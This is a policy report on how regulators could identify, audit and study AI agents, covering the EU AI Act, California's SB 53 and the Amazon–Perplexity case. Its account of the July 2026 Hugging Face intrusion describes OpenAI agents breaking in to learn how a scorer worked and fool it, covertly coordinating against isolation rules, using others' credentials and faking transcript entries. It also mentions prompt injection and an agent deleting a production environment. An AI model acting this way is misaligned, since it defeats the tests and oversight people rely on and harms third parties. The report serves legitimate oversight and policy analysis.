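# Identity, audit and model access: the tools regulators lack for AI agents, and what could supply them

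## What would a regulator need to see of an AI agent, and who holds it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. For example, a chatbot can recommend a hotel, while an agent can also fill in the booking form on the hotel's website and pay. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of the 30 prominent agents it documented were released, or gained major agent features, in 2024 or 2025.

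Public authorities already supervise much of what AI agents now do, including consumer sales, financial trading and the handling of personal data. But when an agent does these things, authorities often lack all three of the tools they need to supervise it: identity (a way to tell whose agent acted), records and audit (a reliable account of what it did, which someone independent can check) and model access (a way to study the model that produced the behaviour).

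### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, including commands to other software. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ordinary code called scaffolding combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) with the user's request, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) groups the capabilities this code adds into planning, memory and the use of tools such as a browser or a payment service. Permissions, such as a stored card, a login or a spending cap, determine what the agent can do with those tools.

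A fault can occur in any of these parts, so someone who examines only the model can miss the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffolding does not pass on all the error messages.

An AI agent involves several parties. The developer trains the model. The operator, which EU law and some research papers call the "deployer", runs the agent. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. A cloud host often supplies the computers. The last party is the website or firm the agent deals with.

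One company can fill several of these roles, or different companies can fill them. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and runs the agent. HubSpot, a business software company, offers a platform where customers configure their own agents using OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues observe that in such arrangements the platform provider cannot foresee every way customers will use their agents, and the customers cannot inspect the model.

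### A booking that goes over budget

In an invented example, a travel company runs a booking agent on a model it rents from a developer. A customer asks for a week in Lisbon for at most 1,500 euros. The agent books non-refundable flights and a hotel for 2,600 euros and charges the customer's stored card.

Lawyers already plan for this. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's note on AI travel agents, lists misread instructions, unauthorised or duplicate reservations and changes without proper approval among the likely failures. A small case has already happened, described in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). A columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen and had them delivered. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records a charge of $31.43 and classes the purchase as unauthorised,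 since the user had asked only for a price comparison.

Unlike the columnist, an authority that receives a complaint from the Lisbon hotel would start without knowing whose agent was involved. It would have five questions to ask.

| Question | Who holds the answer | Tool that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent was it? | The operator knows its customer; the developer and cloud host know which account they bill; the hotel may see only a browser and a card | Identity |
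| What was it allowed to do? | The customer knows the request; the operator holds the limits; the hotel sees a valid login or payment authorisation | Identity, with a signed statement of the permission; records |
| What did it do? | The operator can hold the whole sequence; the hotel and the airline each hold their own part | Records and audit |
| Why did the model act so? | The operator holds the inputs and outputs; the developer controls access to the model's internals | Records; model access |
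| Could it recur? | The developer knows what changed between versions and who else uses the model; each operator knows its own complaints | Audit; model access |

The hotel's difficulty in establishing ownership is typical. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. Seven agents published stable labels and network addresses that a website could check. Six used labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests. These figures describe the market at the end of 2025.

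Permission is hard to establish because the general authorisation and the particular instruction are held in different places. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes how this happens with OAuth, a standard many websites use to let a user authorise an application without handing over a password. The application receives an access token and presents it when making a request. A token the user approved weeks ago may still permit a purchase today, even if today's instruction was to search and not buy. The retailer sees a usable token and completes the sale, while the restriction stays inside the agent provider's systems. The Lisbon customer's limit of 1,500 euros would be held there too, and the hotel could truthfully say that the payment was in order.

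According to an April 2026 article in Fortune, FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, warned firms about agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". To check an agent's actions against both actual and intended authority, a regulator would need to see the permission that the systems recorded and the request that the user made.

The operator has by far the best view of what an agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever runs an agent can in principle see everything that goes in and out of it, whereas the provider of a tool or service sees only the part that concerns its own service. But the operator's view is incomplete. Ezell and colleagues note that a log made of browser snapshots may not show that someone agreed to a data policy in an earlier session, and the user may be the only one who knows which accounts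 and settings the agent had access to.

Developers also keep records for only a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stored nothing unless the law required it. A traveller who disputes a bill after two months may find that the developer has deleted its copy, leaving only the records the travel company chose to keep.

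The model could have overspent for several reasons. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (an unclear task, a broken tool, hostile text on a web page) and "cognitive errors", which are observable flaws in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses and acts. In the Lisbon case, the scaffolding may have dropped the budget before the request reached the model. The hotel's page may have contained hidden instructions to pick the most expensive room, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may have treated 1,500 euros as a price per person.

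A complete log would confirm or rule out the dropped budget and the hidden text. A misreading by the model is harder to confirm. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but that text does not always match the process that produced the action. An investigator may therefore have to rerun the case on the same model version with the same settings. If the harm is serious enough, the investigator may also have to examine the model's internal signals, which requires more access than customers get.

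Whether the overspending could recur depends on where the fault lies. A bug in the travel company's code would affect that company's customers, but a fault in the model could surface at every operator that rents it. Almost all of the 30 agents in the index rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. No single operator would see a fault recurring across companies, so Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to name the exact model version, which would let investigators group cases. They also want developers to log the changes in each new version. Staufer and colleagues remark that the concentration helps supervisors in one way, because they have only a handful of models to understand.

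### Identification and attribution

There are two ways to learn whose agent acted. Identification happens at the time, when the agent declares itself, ideally with a label that the other side can check, like a car's number plate. Attribution happens afterwards, when someone works back from an observed action to the agent, operator or principal responsible, as detectives might trace an unmarked car from paint it left on a wall.

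Identification and attribution can exist separately. An agent may announce that it is an AI without naming anyone, and one that announces nothing may still leave enough evidence for someone to trace it. Identification depends on cooperation, so it works best for companies that want to be recognised and worst for fraudsters. Attribution has to work without the suspect's help, but it needs help from someone else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues that existing remedies fail because there is no technical way to connect what a victim observes to the logs of the company that hosts the model. The hotel has a time and a booking number, but nothing links them to one of the developer's millions of sessions.

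Lawyers need to be able to trace an agent's action to a person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of a national identity scheme for agents in China, points out that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no one to sue. It defines accountability through attribution as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal person. It also warns that this person may be a front for the one who is responsible.

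### Why agents are harder to supervise than ordinary software

An inspector can read the steps a conventional booking program follows, because a programmer wrote them down. An agent is harder to supervise because it chooses its steps as it goes, and the way companies run agents adds to the difficulty.

One model can run as thousands of instances, or running copies, at once. Chan and colleagues note that instances of the same system can have different tools and behave differently under different prompts, so testing one copy gives an investigator only limited evidence about the copy that booked Lisbon. That copy may have existed only for that one task. Harm can come to light long after an instance has stopped, so the records have to be kept after the instance ends. Agents also use tools more than other AI systems do, potentially in shorter periods, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026),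 a paper on the reporting of security incidents.

Agents can also start other agents. The booking agent might hand the hotel search to a sub-agent, which calls a third-party service. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses an outside add-on that fetches sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task. The paper proposes to measure this problem by "attribution completeness", the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of responsibility. Sub-agents also make harm harder to stop. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created one.

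The parties and records involved may also be spread across several firms and countries. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. If the customer in the Lisbon example lives in Vienna, the customer, the hotel and the developer may answer to three different authorities, and the logs may be on a server in a fourth country.

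Part of this difficulty is what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another but has different aims or better information. Kolt applies that theory, together with the common law of agency, to AI agents and identifies four familiar problems. The customer cannot easily tell whether a cheaper flight was available (information asymmetry). A request for "somewhere nice" leaves open how much the agent may decide (authority). An agent built by a profit-making company may not serve only the customer (loyalty). And the customer does not know the sub-agent that searched for hotels (delegation).

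The pay, supervision and punishment that employers rely on work poorly for AI agents. A bonus does not motivate a program with no interest in money, and Kolt notes that many failures of AI agents come from lack of competence anyway. Human supervisors struggle to keep up with the speed and number of actions, and using other AI agents as monitors reintroduces the same weaknesses. Fines and prison do not deter software, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Sanctions therefore have to reach a person or a firm, and several of these will have contributed to any one agent.

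An AI agent is in some ways easier to examine than a human employee. It can automatically produce a detailed record of its activity, and researchers can run experiments on it that they could never run on an employee. This helps a regulator only if someone keeps the record and lets outsiders run the experiments.

### The 2024 visibility proposals

Much of the debate over how to supply this information goes back to Chan and colleagues, who propose three measures for "visibility", which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

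Agent identifiers let selected parties see that an AI agent is involved and, in stronger versions, which one. An identifier can carry an "agent card" with details such as the underlying system, the instance's permissions and the people and firms behind it. If a regulator heard of an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down.

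In real-time monitoring, the operator, or a firm whose service the agent uses, checks actions as they happen and can block them. This suits clear rules, such as a spending limit. A monitor given the Lisbon budget could have paused the booking until the customer approved it, much as banks hold a suspicious payment. Monitoring does not require anyone to keep records, so it appeals to customers who worry about confidentiality, but without records it is of little use to an authority that investigates later.

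Operators and service providers would both keep activity logs of certain inputs and outputs, with more detail where the risk is higher. Investigators could then use the logs to reconstruct events and tie them to particular users' choices.

A separate line of work on AI audits proposes access to the model itself, which is not among the three. Kolt presents the two proposals as complementary.

Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption. If agents handle people's shopping, correspondence and finances, records about agents will also contain information about those people, which governments or companies could abuse. Requiring services to turn away agents without approved identifiers could also push users towards a few large operators.

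The scheme depends on those operators because they can see what their agents do, so it is weaker when people run agents themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that users can then run and modify it without oversight by the original developer. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud hosts could instead ask large customers for proof that they have visibility measures in place, and that banks or websites could refuse agents that lack identifiers. But an agent on a home computer doesn't need a cloud host, and a website may admit it if it passes for a human visitor. If the Lisbon booking had come from such an agent, its principal and its operator could be the same person, the developer might have no record, and the investigator would have only whatever records the hotel, the airline and the card company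 had kept.

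## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion show about the gap?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in an internal test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had only its own records to work from. Identity, audit and model access were each missing or incomplete. The case is unusually well documented, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers all published accounts of it.

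### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face published the first account of the intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had established that an autonomous agent system drove the whole attack, and it had more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct it from. But it did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A few days later, no one had publicly named the source of the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

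OpenAI had the other half of the evidence and was slow to recognise it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages without authorisation and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what those messages meant. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents the next day. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

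Attribution should have been easy in this case because OpenAI was developer, operator and principal at once. It had trained the models, was running them and had set their task. Even so, OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done.

Agent identifiers might not have helped, since OpenAI did not intend these agents to reach outside websites and had little reason to label them for those sites. Like the Lisbon hotel, Hugging Face had no way to link its records to a developer's sessions, and OpenAI eventually made the match from its side. In the same review, OpenAI found that its models had used other people's credentials on four other services during the incident, and it promised to notify the owners.

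### The terms of the outside investigation

In late July OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the terms of their involvement in its opening pages and in a later section on process.

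| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| People | Three: two METR staff members and one Redwood employee on contract to METR |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August; the original plan was two days |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 |
| Questions | Seven: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed |
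| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose; nearly all the material came from 7 July or later |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms in general; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

The seven questions concern the agents' conduct. They leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well OpenAI investigated and repaired it. The dates covered also exclude the warning signs in May and the six days after 13 July, when agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network.

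OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but this seems to have done less damage than it could have. According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The clearest cut was to excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

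OpenAI also controlled what evidence the team saw. The investigators could not search the company's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the set together and noted the gaps in their drafts. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the team already had, chosen by a simpler and broader search. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they ended up with records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board between 7 and 13 July. If the team had stopped after the planned two days, it would have published on a much smaller sample.

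In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's July statement had said that the models wanted the answers to their test, but the agents could already produce those answers. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

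In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the outside team's report far more revealing than OpenAI's own. He complained that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. The outside team could not address those subjects because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover them.

### Investigating a model that nobody could run

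OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that it never planned to release. The investigators could not query the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to research.

Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a reasonable precaution, but it also prevents experiments on the model. Wijk and colleagues had only transcripts, which let them describe how the agents reasoned during the intrusion. They could not test whether changing the instructions would make the behaviour disappear, or whether the model would have gone further in a different setting. OpenAI says it quarantined the model's weights, so supervised experiments should still be possible if the company agrees.

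The investigators also depended on OpenAI's models. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that had itself played a smaller part in the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and their work was hard to spot-check. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports the researchers' warning that this reliance could weaken the investigation. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, though the team found only small-scale trials of this.

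Hugging Face had met a related problem two weeks earlier. It first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The METR and Redwood team ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave the team a version of its model without them. An authority investigating an incident of this size will need capable models without such blocks, preferably from a company it is not investigating.

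### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI is based in California, where a 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A deputy director of that office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, and nobody reported an injury. Amendments had already narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

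The exemption for evaluations fits a test that stays in the laboratory, but this one reached another company's production systems. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

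The companies had no duty to report the intrusion, so the public learned the details from them and from the investigators OpenAI let in. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in Tech Policy Press for congressional hearings and mandatory incident reports. The group particularly wants to know what happened between the day Hugging Face repelled the agents and the day OpenAI noticed them.

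### Can an investigation on the company's terms be independent?

Critics mostly praise the investigators but object to the terms they worked under. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. He thinks it is still an open question what OpenAI knew and when. Some readers of the report went further and refused to call it independent. A company that picks the dates and questions, can cut the text and decides whether to invite the investigators back has a great deal of influence over them, even if it never uses its powers unfairly.

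The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But an auditor who needs the company's goodwill to get future work has a reason to soften its report, and readers can't tell how much that affected this one.

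Wijk and colleagues also make a good case for having gone into OpenAI. The company was still investigating when they arrived, so they could question nine of its researchers in some depth. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, extended their stay twice and raised the limits on how fast they could process data. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". On the questions it covered, the exercise gave the public far better answers than OpenAI's July statement had. But nothing obliged OpenAI to be so forthcoming, and I would not infer that the next company will be.

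Control over what outside evaluators publish is still in dispute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication, for fear of losing trade secrets. Another source said the details a laboratory most wants to protect can be the ones that matter for judging a model's risk.

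*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wants only to remove secrets, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. That is close to the arrangement METR had.

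### From invited experts to accident investigators

Before the team went to OpenAI, METR proposed making investigations routine, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every serious case of an agent acting against its developer's or user's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. In a May report, METR had documented 44 such incidents at major developers.

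A root-cause investigation would ask which training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would remove it. METR lists what outsiders would need for this:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked
- interviews with staff
- the ability to search the training data for similar incidents

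Ideally, researchers would also retrain models without parts of the training data, to see which parts mattered. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests shorter ones to establish basic facts first. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was one of the shorter kind. The team got transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

METR's proposal is addressed to companies, which can decline it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of aviation accidents and issues safety recommendations. Two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, want a similar federal body for serious AI incidents, according to Common Dreams. The new body could compel documents and testimony, would have staff able to examine the systems involved, and could bring in experts such as METR. They point out that the NTSB can issue subpoenas,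 whereas everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

An investigator with powers like these could have demanded the records from May and June and questioned the managers who handled the incident on 5 July. It could have set its own questions and extended the period under review when the evidence pointed outside it. It also would not have had to worry about losing future access.

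Subpoenas would not solve everything. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data fitted together, and staff who fear legal consequences may explain less. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so an AI counterpart modelled on it would still need a regulator to act on them. Between 16 and 20 July, even an investigator with subpoena power would have struggled to know which company to subpoena.

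One bill before Congress would create a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, November 2026). Another, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would license "Independent Verification Organizations" to check the most advanced developers. An August opinion piece in Fortune compares these organizations to the outside auditors of company accounts. If that comparison holds, they would complement an accident investigator, not replace one.

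## Why do current laws show regulators so little of what agents do?

California's narrow definition of an incident kept the Hugging Face intrusion out of the state's reporting system, but regulators would still learn little about AI agents from a wider definition alone. Lawmakers wrote most current AI rules for large models or sensitive uses, so the companies behind many agents do not have to give regulators records or reports. Some of those companies also benefit from being hard to trace. Even if a legislature wanted to require labels and logs, there is no agreed format for them and there are few officials to read them.

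### Agents that fall between the rules

The EU AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. Neither the Act nor the related request for technical standards uses the term "agent" (WatersTechnology, *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo*), but an agent still counts as an AI system. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), researchers' summary of their own analysis of the law, concludes that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice.

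The Act places its duties on "providers", who develop a system or model and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and on "deployers", who use a system professionally. The travel company in the Lisbon example would be both provider and deployer of its booking agent, while the developer would be the provider of the model. Six provisions matter most for records, disclosure and incidents.

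| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system able to record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keeping the logs under their control for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keeping the logs under their control for at least six months; telling providers and authorities about incidents | Same dates |
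| Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
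| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reporting serious incidents to national authorities | 2 August 2026, though probably without effect until later |

The three logging provisions cover only "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems used for listed purposes, including recruitment, education, policing and access to essential services. The Lisbon travel company would not have to keep a log under the Act for its booking agent, because booking a holiday is not a listed purpose, but it would for a similar agent that screened job applicants.

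Even for high-risk systems, the logging duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them a few days before the deadline because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly, unless public authorities use them. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for some time without the logs that an identical agent launched a month later would need. Replacing the agent's underlying model might count as a significant change, but the regulation does not make this clear.

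Once the duties start, the logs may still contain less than an investigator needs. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires records of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events to log, at least until there are standards. The article does not mention tool calls, permissions or the person an agent acts for.

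Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 sets the same limit for deployers. The limit is reasonable, but it means a company that arranges for logs to stay on the user's own device has none to keep. Someone who runs an agent at home for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

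Companies that hold logs may struggle to produce them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies. However, they often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI went ahead on schedule. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the postponement did not apply to it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the only extra time under Article 50 was for marking synthetic content, and that ended on 2 December 2026.

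This duty would not have helped the Lisbon hotel much. It protects people, and an agent that fills in a web form is probably not interacting with one. If the agent telephoned the reception desk, the clerk would have to be told that the caller was an AI, but not whose AI it was. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines, which could clarify such cases, were still in draft in July.

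### Incidents below the threshold

Article 73 of the Act should work as an alarm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes its purpose as an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
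- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the EU AI Act's general deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it, shortened to ten days for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a legal paper, criticises the Act as vague about when an incident becomes serious enough to report.

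The EU AI Act's *Article 73* may not bind anyone yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027 because the Omnibus delayed them without also delaying Article 73.

Article 55 is in force, but it binds the developers of the largest models, not the companies that build agents on them. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The developer in the Lisbon example might never hear of the overspending, because the complaint would go to the travel company. According to Tech Policy Press, the rules on misuse are split in a similar way: model providers must address it, while companies that provide agents face only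 general cybersecurity requirements. The code also recognises that harm can arise between several agents when no single output is harmful, but it does not establish whether model developers are responsible for preventing that.

The American state laws are narrower still. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves some of its duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

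- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

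"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a weapon of mass destruction. Only the deception category lets the state learn of a problem before anyone is harmed. Reports are usually due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

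New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its definitions close to California's.

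Even fully in force, these laws would probably not have required a report on either of two recent agent failures. Tech Policy Press reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Two months later, an agent running on OpenClaw published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Programming is not on the EU's high-risk list, the outage was reversible and nobody was injured.

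High thresholds save companies the cost of reporting trivial incidents and small agencies the work of reading the reports. But they also allow small, recurring faults to go unreported. It would take hundreds of thousands of bookings like the one in Lisbon to cause a billion dollars of damage, and a regulator that relied on these laws could miss all of them.

### Why a company may prefer to be hard to trace

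Websites can block an agent that identifies itself, or treat it differently from a human customer. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser avoids this, and its operator is harder to find when something goes wrong. A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, shows how the law can strengthen operators' incentive to keep their agents hidden.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. It alleged that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had agreed to.

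On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes the ruling to how the assistant communicates. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the user "accessed" Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win on either statute.

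The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as right both legally and technically, because users operate the tool (EFF). McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had already called the district court's decision "shockingly poor". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

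The decision concerns only a preliminary order, not the final outcome, and leaves Amazon free to sue on other grounds, such as breach of its terms of service. The judges said the result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website's servers directly. They did not decide whether agents must identify themselves.

Even so, the ruling gives companies a reason to choose a design that is harder to trace. If an agent's requests pass through the customer's computer, the company runs less risk under the anti-hacking laws, but the connection reaches the website from the customer's machine. An agent that runs on the company's servers is easier for the website to trace but exposes the company to more risk. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, the only agent in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests, with a browser that ran on its own servers.

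Amazon also had a commercial interest. A shop that can recognise every agent can block its competitors' agents, so a general duty to identify agents might need rules about when a website may refuse them.

Reporting laws also give companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely. The deadlines in SB 53 and Article 73 start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so a company that monitors closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. Detailed logs can also become evidence against the company that kept them. Good records help an honest operator defend itself, but an operator that expects to be at fault may prefer to keep few.

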